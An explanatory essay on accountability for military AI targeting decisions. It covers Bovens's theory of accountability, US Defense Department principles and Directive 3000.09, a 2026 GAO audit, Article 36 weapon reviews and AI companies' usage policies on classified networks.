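# Accountability for Military AI Decisions and the Role of Published Policies

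## What accountability requires and which documents are offered for it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, to find and rank targets and, in some weapons, to select the target. Several governments have published principles and directives on how their forces may do this, and companies that supply the software have published policies on how customers may use it. The records of particular decisions mostly remain secret. The question of accountability is whether anyone can still establish what happened in a given case, judge it and impose consequences. Most of the public evidence is American, because the United States publishes the most and has had the sharpest disputes.

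### An invented strike

Suppose that during a war, targeting software lists a two-storey building at the edge of a town as a recommended target, labelled "command post". An officer in an operations centre looks at the recommendation and approves it. An aircraft destroys the building, killing nine people. Neighbours tell reporters that the dead were two families. The defence ministry replies that a human made the decision, that the strike complied with the ministry's published AI principles, and that the details are classified.

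The ministry could give that reply, word for word, after quite different events. Perhaps the officer compared the recommendation with drone video from the same morning, asked a military lawyer for advice, and had good reason to think that enemy staff were inside and the families were not. Or perhaps the officer had eighty recommendations to clear in one shift, spent forty seconds on this one, and never learned that the newest picture of the building was a year old. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know what the officer saw and did, which rule applied, and how much the officer relied on the software's label. The outsider would also need somebody with the power to act on the answer.

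Real strikes have left the public in much the same position. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The commentary *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that nearly 200 children and teachers died and that most of the blame has fallen on human error. Writers at Just Security, a US law and policy site, noted that it was not yet clear how much AI had contributed. In September witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

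### Accountability as a relation

Much of the writing on AI accountability borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union rather than war. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

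The ministry's statement about the destroyed building is not an account under this definition. It gives information to the general public, which Bovens explicitly says does not count, and nobody who receives it can make the officer or the ministry answer further questions.

Scholars have disagreed about the last element, the consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks the possibility of a sanction belongs in the definition, because without it the actor only hands over information and risks nothing. He does not require actual punishment, so a forum that hears an officer out and finds the decision sound has still held the officer to account. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress. The consequence may be a criminal sentence, a resignation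 or bad publicity, and a different body may impose it. Auditors, for example, usually expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to press the minister.

It is often hard to say who the actor is, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In the invented strike, engineers trained the software, analysts fed it data, a commander decided how quickly the officers should work, a lawyer may have advised, and one officer pressed the button. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a body, or call the person at the top to account and let blame pass down the ranks. It can also hold every member answerable for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt, or try to measure each person's contribution. The last option is the fairest but needs by far the most evidence. Blaming the software gives the forum nobody to hold accountable because, as Kun (2025) observes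 in *Can AI be Accountable?*, in too many cases people cannot question today's AI, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it.

Forums also differ. A parliamentary committee would ask whether the strike was politically wise, a court whether it was legal, and an inspector general (an official who investigates a department from within the government) whether it followed procedure. A lawyer who advised on it might answer to a professional body. Human rights groups and the affected families, who tend to ask most of the questions in military cases, form what Bovens calls a social forum. He doubts that such forums provide accountability in the full sense, since they often lack any power to judge or sanction.

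Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a mechanism, the relation just described, from the much looser idea of accountability as a virtue, a general term of praise for officials who behave openly and fairly. He cites Melvin Dubnick's survey of bills proposed to the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, 50 to 70 bills had "accountability" in the title, and most hardly used the word again. Richard Mulgan, in *'Accountability'*, warned that stretching the word in this way can weaken the importance of external scrutiny. The warning applies to military AI because a ministry can call itself accountable in the loose sense while answering to no outside forum.

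### Responsibility, transparency and oversight

Three neighbouring words often stand in for accountability, and the invented strike helps to separate them.

Responsibility concerns duty and blame. The officer had a duty to take care before approving the strike and may deserve blame for it afterwards, even if nobody ever asks about it. An officer can also be accountable for a decision, and have to explain it in detail, without having done anything wrong.

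Transparency is the availability of information. If the ministry published the software's design and error rates, that would help a forum, but nobody would have had to explain why this building was hit. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) describes the difference as one between a passive invitation to look for yourself and an active explanation of how a thing works and why. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military's own operators understand a system, from external transparency towards other states and the public. Armed forces commit far more readily to the internal kind. So accountability can exist without publicity, for instance if a court hears the officer behind closed doors and can convict.

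Oversight is ongoing supervision. It includes testing software before use, approving budgets and watching operations as they take place, and it can stop a strike before it happens. Bovens similarly distinguishes accountability from control. Orders, directives and financial incentives all steer conduct, but none of them requires anybody to justify what they did. Accountability examines past conduct, but it also influences later conduct, because people who expect questions prepare for them. An officer who knows that someone will review each approval may well take longer than forty seconds.

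### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

The software in the invented strike is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), militaries have had such systems since the 1970s. Early versions followed hand-written decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data, recognise objects in video, sift intercepted messages and draft briefings. The US military's Maven Smart System, a prominent example, combines satellite, drone and other data to pick out objects and people of interest. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the Department of Defense has reportedly used AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran, rank them and evaluate whether the targeting was legal. The explainer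 also cites a report that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Those figures are old for a fast-moving technology, but they show why it matters how an officer treats a recommendation. People tend to defer to automated advice, a tendency known as automation bias.

The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Some designs let a human supervisor override the weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

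Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI often fails to carry over to another, and this holds for accountability. After an autonomous weapon has struck, a forum has to look for the people who designed, approved and activated it, perhaps long before the strike. With a decision-support system, a person always formally makes the decision, so the actor is easy to name. The forum may be tempted to stop there, even though the officer's approval may have added very little to the software's output.

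### Four kinds of document

Governments and companies answer questions about such systems by pointing to documents. These fall into four kinds, with different authors and very different force.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government principles and directives | A defence ministry, a head of government or a group of states | Principles: nobody, until another instrument makes them binding. Directives: the government's own officials and forces | The issuing authority; a legislature can order changes by law |
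| Company usage policies | The supplier of the AI system | Customers who have accepted the policy | The supplier, unless a contract fixes the text |
| Contract terms | The supplier and the ministry | Those two parties | Both, by agreement |
| Review documents | An investigator, an inspector general, a testing office or a company's reviewers | Usually nobody, until a commander, court or legislature acts on them | The body that wrote or commissioned the review, which often also decides how much to publish |

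Even a binding directive may leave wide discretion. US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons does not ban weapons that find and fire on targets without human involvement. The Brennan Center explains that senior officials must instead review whether such a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that broader human input into where and how forces use the weapon may meet that standard. A 2024 White House memorandum set out safeguards for AI in national security but let agencies waive them where they would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

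The scope of a directive matters as much as its wording. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Department to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change". The revision would bring the directive closer to covering cases like the invented strike, in which software helped choose the target and a person released an ordinary bomb.

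A supplier's published usage policy can conflict with its contract. A contract for "all lawful purposes" lets the military use the system for anything the law permits, including uses the policy forbids. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked for contractual limits on the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in spying on Americans. The Department refused, designated the company a supply chain risk and, as Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts, signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. A customer with other suppliers can refuse a restriction even when it matters greatly to the company.

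### From rule to consequence

Bovens's relation needs certain things in place before it can work on a particular strike, and they form a chain. There has to be a *rule* against which to judge the conduct, a *record* of what happened, an *examiner* with the right to see that record, a *finding* that applies the rule to the record, and a *consequence* that somebody can impose. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for software built on language models, divides accountability into a slightly different five elements and likewise holds that the relation exists only when all of them are present. If any one link of the chain breaks in the invented strike, the account stops there:

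- **Rule.** The ministry's principles call for "appropriate" human judgement, and nothing defines what an officer must check before approving a recommendation. The examiner can describe the forty seconds but has no standard by which to call them too short.
- **Record.** The software stored its recommendation and overwrote the image behind it. Nobody can now establish how old the picture was. Hehir reports a real case of this sort: asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Department answered that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.
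- **Examiner.** A complete record sits on a classified network, and the only people who may open it are those who ran the strike. Legislatures do have committees with access to secrets, but *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which covers six democracies, concludes that the governing statutes generally bar such bodies from particular ongoing operations.
- **Finding.** An inspector reads everything and reports that the software worked as designed. That may be true, and it leaves open whether the officer should have approved the strike.
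- **Consequence.** The inspector concludes that the approval was careless. The report goes into a file, no commander has to respond to it, and the officers on the next shift work exactly as before.

A strong link does not make up for a missing one, so even a very detailed directive cannot replace an image that has been overwritten. This matters because most published documents, whether principles, usage policies or contracts, supply only the rule. An organisation can also have an excellent rule on paper and persistently break it, which sociologists call decoupling. Of the four kinds of document, only reviews regularly contain findings about what somebody did, and they depend on a record that somebody else controls.

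### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Defenders of secrecy argue that disclosure would help the enemy. If the ministry released the file on the building, an opponent would learn which telephones it had intercepted, how sharp its drone cameras were, and what patterns the software took for a command post. People could die as a result, including informants and the ministry's own soldiers. Marijan, who wants more transparency, accepts much of this argument. She notes that too much openness about how a system works could show hostile actors how to poison its data or interfere with its operation, and that states fear losing a technical edge. Defenders of secrecy also make a constitutional argument that elected governments answer for the use of force, and that neither a software company nor a newspaper has a mandate to decide which military secrets the public should see. On this view,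 the proper forums are commanders, military courts and cleared inspectors.

Critics point to past errors. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker who had been loading water jugs into his car, along with nine other civilians, seven of them children. In testimony on US counter-terrorism, Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, cited press reports based on newly declassified video of a drone strike that killed ten civilians and on hidden Pentagon records of failure in air strikes. It added that the public often does not hear of operations at all. Critics argue that the officials who decide what to classify are often the ones whom disclosure would embarrass, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal to disclose is justified or merely convenient for those officials.

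Both arguments are sound within limits, but they apply more strongly to some parts of a file than to others. A living informant's name may need protection for decades, but a year after the strike it is much harder to justify keeping secret the age of a photograph of a building that no longer exists. The danger of informing an enemy is a reason not to publish a file, but it is a weak reason to withhold it from an independent examiner who is cleared to read it and forbidden to publish it. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls people and bodies in that role secrecy surrogates. Critics can accept such examiners only if the examiners are independent of the chain of command and can see the record itself rather than a ministry's summary.

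## Government principles, directives and weapon reviews

When a defence ministry answers questions about a strike by citing its AI principles, the value of that answer depends on whether the principles reached the people who built and used the software. The American commitment to "traceable" military AI is a good test case because it seems to promise to keep the evidence that the families in the hypothetical strike would need. The Department of Defense has also published enough since 2020 for outsiders to follow the term from the Secretary's office down to a programme office, the team that buys and manages a particular system.

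### Following "traceable" down the hierarchy

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five AI Ethical Principles, under which the Department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant personnel should understand the technology, its development and its operation well enough for their work, and that methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent and auditable. These requirements concern the system itself, so a developer could satisfy them by keeping good records of the training data and tests. They do not require anyone to store what an officer saw on the screen on the day of a strike. The Department could therefore have a fully traceable targeting system and still be unable to reconstruct any particular use of it. The principle also does not require any particular office to produce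 a document, and it sets no penalty for noncompliance.

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed the principles in a second memo and defined six "tenets" for putting them into practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, published on 14 October 2026. The tenets cover governance, the trust of the troops who use the systems, the life cycle of a product from purchase to retirement, the checking of requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. Traceability has no tenet of its own, so anyone who wanted to act on it had to work out where it fit among the six. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the document is a memo and "not a department instruction", though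 the Department had signalled that its staff should implement it. A department instruction sets out procedures that officials must follow. Components (the armed services, defense agencies and similar bodies) could fall short of the memo without failing any formal check.

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, published in 2022, was the first of the three documents to say who should do what. It divided the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to named organisations. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) writes guidance and policy for the whole Department, while the components carry out the work and find the people and money for it themselves. One of the first lines finished was the appointment of a Responsible AI lead in each component. Lines that a component does not finish stay open on the CDAO's list.

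The programme office sits below the Pathway and works mainly from acquisition rules. Most custom software falls under the Software Acquisition Pathway, a binding procedure that lists the plans a team must write and the approvals it must obtain before development starts. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the AI commitments carry over into those rules. They invented a programme called Targeting AI, which fuses imagery, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator, and took it through the planning phase on paper. At five points they checked whether the governing documents required something definite, such as a plan with set contents or a decision by a named official. They rated coverage "explicit" if so, "partial" if the guidance was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent"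 if there was none. They took a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps as a control.

Testing was rated explicit, provided that the office also finds and uses the CDAO's supplementary guidance. The other four points (data, traceability, maintenance over time and human oversight) were rated partial. On traceability, the cybersecurity rules were strong, but no required document links a fielded release to the versions of the data, training settings, model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and other software that went into it. The Secretary adopted the word "traceable" in 2020, but even in this narrow sense it had not become a documentation requirement. After a targeting failure, the team might therefore be unable to tell whether an attacker had exploited the code, somebody had poisoned the data or an outside component had been faulty.

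Lugo and Davis also found plenty of direction on human oversight in the principles, the 2021 memo and the 2022 Pathway, but the acquisition procedure requires no oversight plan and has no review gate for responsible AI. Programme managers are subject to the policy, yet nobody has to verify before full development begins that an operator will be able to supervise and override the system. An office could therefore ignore the principles and still pass the gates. The flight-planning program did not have this problem because a planner can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather, and ordinary software rules cover that well enough.

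This is an analysis of documents. The programme is fictional, one person did all the coding, and the study stops at the end of planning, so a real office with an experienced manager may do much better than the rules require. The collection of documents also dates from November 2025. Since then the Department's chief information officer has issued an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that makes a form of traceability mandatory. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* quotes its requirement that teams keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software" and include it in the evidence they submit with the product. The instruction covers AI as a programming tool, so if a developer used a language model to write the map display of a targeting system, the team must record which model it was. The reported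 wording does not clearly extend to the model that ranks the buildings on the map. Even so, the instruction shows that the Department can make "traceable" binding with little text.

### What the 2026 audit found

GAO reviewed the whole effort because a Senate committee report had called for it. Press accounts differ on whom GAO surveyed. KJZZ reported ten officials, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describe a survey of ten components, each asked about one selected use of AI. The second description fits the report, which covers use cases from selected components, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). The ten responses were therefore given on behalf of organisations.

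The fieldwork ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. EconoTimes reports that all ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to the chosen case. Nine had set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body in their guidance, and seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight. Four said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any.

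The ten cases GAO examined were fewer than three percent of the 378 uses of AI that the CDAO counted across the Department in February 2026, and the CDAO thought the true number was higher. GAO warned that its results could not show how widely the findings apply. In 2022, GAO had found that the Department's AI inventory left out classified activities, which makes any such percentage hard to interpret.

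The components also answered questions about themselves, and because they have reasons to present their work favourably, their admissions are more believable than their claims. Three components did not know whether anyone would monitor a system, so there is probably no firm plan that the people responsible have read. The seven positive answers are statements of intent, and a survey cannot show whether monitoring took place. The answers about risk are harder to interpret. Six components had identified risks in operational use, which is part of the job and does not necessarily reflect badly on them. The four that had not may have had safe systems or may not have looked. For the four systems with no matching requirements, a contractor could deliver exactly what the Department had ordered without addressing the tenets, though this does not establish that the systems are dangerous. None of the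 ten answers concerns a particular decision to use force.

The administrative findings, which rest on records and interviews, are firmer. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort remained incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the Department issued it. In February, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts and was unlikely to fill more during a reorganisation. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are supposed to share information, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division was busy with guidance on generative AI and other work. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which draws on later pages of the GAO report, adds that this made it hard for Joint Staff officials to coordinate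 tasks from the 2022 plan and for the Air Force to get other components' practices while it was building its own governance structure. Most of the survey took place while the council was not meeting, which may explain some of the uncertainty in the answers.

The reorganisation moved the CDAO down a level. Since August 2025 its chief has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* recounts that a 2021 memo had instead sought an "empowered" officer with the standing to supervise other offices. Some analysts feared that the move would bury the Department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argued the opposite in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying that the Department's innovation bodies had been able to move much faster since they were put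 under one chief technology officer. Both may be right, since Mapes was talking about delivering AI and the unfilled posts are in the division that checks it.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Department agreed to both, but GAO cannot compel it to do either. The Department met an earlier recommendation, from GAO's 2022 review, by setting up a yearly check on whether its AI strategy needed revision. But recommendations on the AI workforce, from a separate GAO report, were still open in September 2025, and the Department had supplied no further information about them. In October 2026 GAO went further and asked Congress to consider ordering the Department to act on two old recommendations, one about who is responsible for which part of the collaboration on AI and the other about identifying the AI workforce. Representative Don Bacon had already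 complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the Department often struggled with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

### The case for principles that bind nobody

Supporters of principles can accept all these findings and still think the principles worthwhile. They argue first that principles are quicker to adopt, because a Secretary can simply sign them, whereas an instruction has to pass through every office it affects. Detailed rules written in 2020 would also have been based on the AI of that year. Their second argument is that principles provide a common vocabulary, so that an engineer, a lawyer and a pilot who have all learned what "governable" means can at least discuss the same question. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology went further, telling Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally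 effective AI, because proper testing shows troops what a system can and cannot do. On that view, most people in the Department have an interest in following the principles, and compulsion is less necessary than critics suppose.

The best-supported argument is that principles prepare the way for rules. The Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires the AI in such weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles and the 2022 Pathway, so the voluntary principles became binding for one class of system after three years. The published plan also helped GAO measure progress. Without the Department's written list of 64 assigned lines of effort, GAO could not have reported that 29 were unfinished.

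This is a fair defence of principles as a first stage, but it becomes weaker as the years pass without a second one. Shared vocabulary does little to help a forum decide whether forty seconds was long enough to approve a strike. Since nothing outside the Department fixes what the words mean, its leaders can change the meaning as quickly as they adopted it.

### The January 2026 strategy

Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, released in January 2026, redefined Responsible AI. As GAO summarises the passage, the term now means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, with a model's "objectivity" as a primary criterion in procurement. The strategy also called for an "AI-first" force, set new timelines and required metrics for how new AI affects the mission. It was one of three technology memos that the Department released on the same evening. *Pentagon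 rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* (Freedberg, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that the Department was "done running a peacetime science fair".

The earlier documents had also promised speed. The 2022 Pathway presented Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy, on the theory that troops will adopt a system sooner if they trust it. The earlier documents treated doubt about whether the technology worked as the obstacle to adoption, and testing, training and monitoring by the Department as the remedy. The 2026 text instead identifies the obstacle as suppliers whose terms restrict the customer. A phrase that used to describe the Department's duties now describes a condition on its suppliers, and this change led directly to the year's dispute over "all lawful purposes" contracts.

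Defenders of the strategy point to rivals' heavy investment and the danger of sending troops to war with worse tools than the enemy's. They can add that the law of war applies whatever the Department calls its AI policy, and that the principles are still in effect. GAO treats them as current. But EconoTimes notes that the strategy also directed the CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line with it. An official who has to choose between an old principle without a deadline and a new order with one will readily follow the order. In September 2026, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were increasingly concerned that agencies were putting AI adoption ahead of effective governance.

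### Britain and the Political Declaration

The British Ministry of Defence has gone further in writing its principles into internal orders. *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024, is a Joint Service Publication, and staff must follow the directions in the first part of such documents. It turns the ethical principles of 2022 into duties that apply throughout the life of an AI project, including an assessment of ethical risk, and it makes named senior officers in each defence organisation responsible for ensuring that these duties are met. An examiner inside government could therefore ask a particular officer for a particular assessment, but the publication gives outsiders no right to see it.

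The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding. Its commitments include familiar measures such as legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing, training, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also includes a version of "traceable", under which methods, data sources and documentation should be transparent to a state's own defence personnel and open to audit by them. The American principle refers less explicitly to "relevant personnel". A state can fully meet this transparency commitment while telling other governments and its own public nothing. The declaration has no inspectors, and no body decides whether a state has kept its word. Critics can, however, quote the public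 text at a government that has endorsed it.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds officials in a way the principles do not, because a weapon within its scope needs approvals that can be refused. The Department first issued it in November 2012. Its stated purpose then, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), was to make failures leading to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. The Department revised the directive in January 2023 and said that its core remained unchanged, in an announcement carried by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

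If a contractor offers a small armed drone that searches an area and attacks vehicles it recognises as tanks, the programme office first has to classify it. Because the drone chooses which of the tanks it finds to attack, it counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, even if a supervisor can stop it.

Both kinds have to meet the general standards, starting with "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats explained at United Nations talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would be useless if a person had to approve each shot, but it would be alarming if a weapon that hunts people in a town could fire without approval. A commander using the tank-hunting drone might exercise the required judgement by studying the area, confirming that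 it holds no civilian vehicles of similar shape and limiting the flight to twenty minutes. The directive sets no minimum level of judgement, so an examiner who thought the commander's preparation careless would have no standard to measure it against, just as in the invented strike.

The performance standards are more definite. The drone must pass realistic tests and stay within set limits of time and area. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface. When software changes after testing, engineers must test again to confirm that the safety features still work. In a June letter, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, described the directive as the Pentagon's core policy document in this area since January 2023.

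After that comes the question of senior review. The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they cannot start choosing targets for themselves if they lose contact with the operator;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire at objects rather than people;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again by firing at objects;
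- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against objects.

The tank-hunting drone fits none of these, so it needs two approvals. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials decide again. MilitarySpot's repost of the Department's 2023 announcement describes this as "something more" than the extensive testing and management oversight that any weapon needs. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

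The public cannot tell how demanding this process is. The Department has not published which weapons the senior officials have reviewed, how many they have refused or which waivers the Deputy Secretary has granted, although Congress has ordered reports to its own committees. If there are no publicly known cases, companies may be designing their weapons to fall within the exemptions, the officials may be approving weapons in secret, or the services may have found that they do not need such weapons yet. The process may also be deterring bad proposals before anyone submits them, which would be a success, but the public could not distinguish that from a process nobody uses.

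On 5 June 2026 a presidential order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, required the Department to update the directive within 90 days. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the order also requires annual reviews "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. Gallego asked Hegseth what would protect troops and civilians if the new version shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He warned of friendly fire as well as civilian harm. There is a reasonable case for some revision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* concluded that the definitions needed an update, and yearly reviews would suit such a fast-changing technology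 better than the ten-year gap between the first two versions.

The deadline, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave as early September, has passed, and no revised text appears to have been published. It is unclear whether the Department is late or has finished a revision without publishing it, so outsiders cannot be sure that officials are still applying the 2023 version. Congress may settle some of the content by statute. The House committee's bill calls for an update covering many of the same issues as the Senate committee's, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the House bill as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon, and the future of the Senate version as uncertain.

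### Legal reviews of new weapons

Waivers cannot remove the legal review, which also has a basis outside the Department's own policy. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so a state that buys a finished product must also review it. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but it has required legal reviews of its own weapons since the 1970s.

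The reviewer, usually a government or military lawyer, first asks whether a specific treaty bans or restricts the weapon, as treaties do for biological weapons and blinding lasers. The second question is whether the weapon causes injury or suffering beyond what its military purpose requires. The third, which matters most for AI, is whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users cannot aim it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Parties to the Protocol also consider severe and lasting damage to the environment. The reviewer judges the weapon in its normal or expected use, because almost any weapon can be used illegally and would fail a review that had to rule out every misuse.

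In the United States, each armed service's own lawyers conduct weapon reviews. In Britain, military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence doctrine centre do so, and the ministry has published a description of their procedure. Governments everywhere rarely publish the reviews themselves. Article 36 does not require publication, and a review contains information useful to an enemy, such as the conditions in which the weapon fails. Governments also treat the reviews as confidential legal advice, and manufacturers want their test data kept private. These are serious reasons to withhold technical annexes, but weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a review took place, its date, or a one-sentence conclusion. Most governments do not publish those either. The ministry's lawyer gives the ministry an opinion, and no outside forum, in Bovens's sense, hears the reasoning.

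Learning software makes the central test harder to apply. A reviewer can examine how accurately a guided bomb lands and expect others of the same type to perform much the same, but an image classifier's accuracy varies with the images it is given. Maven, for example, reportedly had difficulty with tanks in snow. The legal question of whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target therefore becomes one about error rates under particular conditions, and the law sets no acceptable rate. A careful lawyer can approve the weapon for stated conditions only, such as open desert in daylight. Somebody then has to make sure that the commander who receives the weapon knows the limit, and if the review is unpublished, the limit is hard for anyone else to enforce.

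Frequent updates make it hard to keep a weapon review current. Engineers may retrain a model every few weeks on new images from the front, and each new version can behave differently from the one the lawyer approved. A full review of each version would take longer than the version stays in service, but without further review the approval would cover only software that is no longer in use. The usual compromise is to review again after a significant change, but the people making the changes then decide what counts as significant. Lugo and Davis found no settled standard for this in the acquisition rules. They warn that teams may treat material changes to a model as ordinary software updates, and that the guidance sets no common thresholds at which falling performance must lead to retraining or a new authorisation. They were writing about acquisition, but the lack of thresholds also affects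 lawyers who rely on the programme office to report significant changes.

Lawyers also disagree about whether software that recommends targets, like that in the invented strike, needs a legal review. Some hold that a system which shapes the choice of targets is part of a "means or method of warfare" and therefore falls under Article 36, while others would confine the duty to the weapon that the aircraft carried. If a state takes the narrower view, its lawyers will have reviewed the bomb decades ago but not the software that chose the building.

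The reviews themselves are now under pressure to move faster. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. Many of these would fall under the exemption for supervised defence against objects, so the senior officials would never see them, and the legal and safety reviews would be among the main remaining checks. According to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a copy of the Department's announcement, lawyers must generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and components must share completed reviews. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

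Much of this is sensible. A base under attack by cheap drones cannot wait months for an opinion that another service's lawyers have already written, and the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. However, the existing guidance is vague about what counts as a "material change" in a system that learns, and ten days is a short time to question a manufacturer's test results. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Neither account of the memo mentions a similar duty to explain an approval, so under the terms as first announced, a reviewer must justify a rejection but may never have to justify an approval. Some of those terms may have changed, since Vincent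 (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on 10 November that the Secretary had issued a corrected version.

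## Company usage policies on classified military networks

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy objected to usage policies, which are rules that AI companies write for all their customers. A company can enforce its policy on an ordinary commercial service because it runs the model on computers it controls, can scan what customers ask and can close accounts. Armed forces do their most sensitive work on classified networks, which are closed to anyone without a security clearance. Whether a company can enforce its policy there depends on what it can see and do after handing over the model.

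Companies rarely publish details of their usage policies on classified military networks. The best description is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department of Defense in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin wrote the order, relying largely on sworn declarations by two Anthropic executives, which the government did not rebut. The declarations describe Claude Gov, a version of the company's Claude model for national security users that the Department had used since March 2025.

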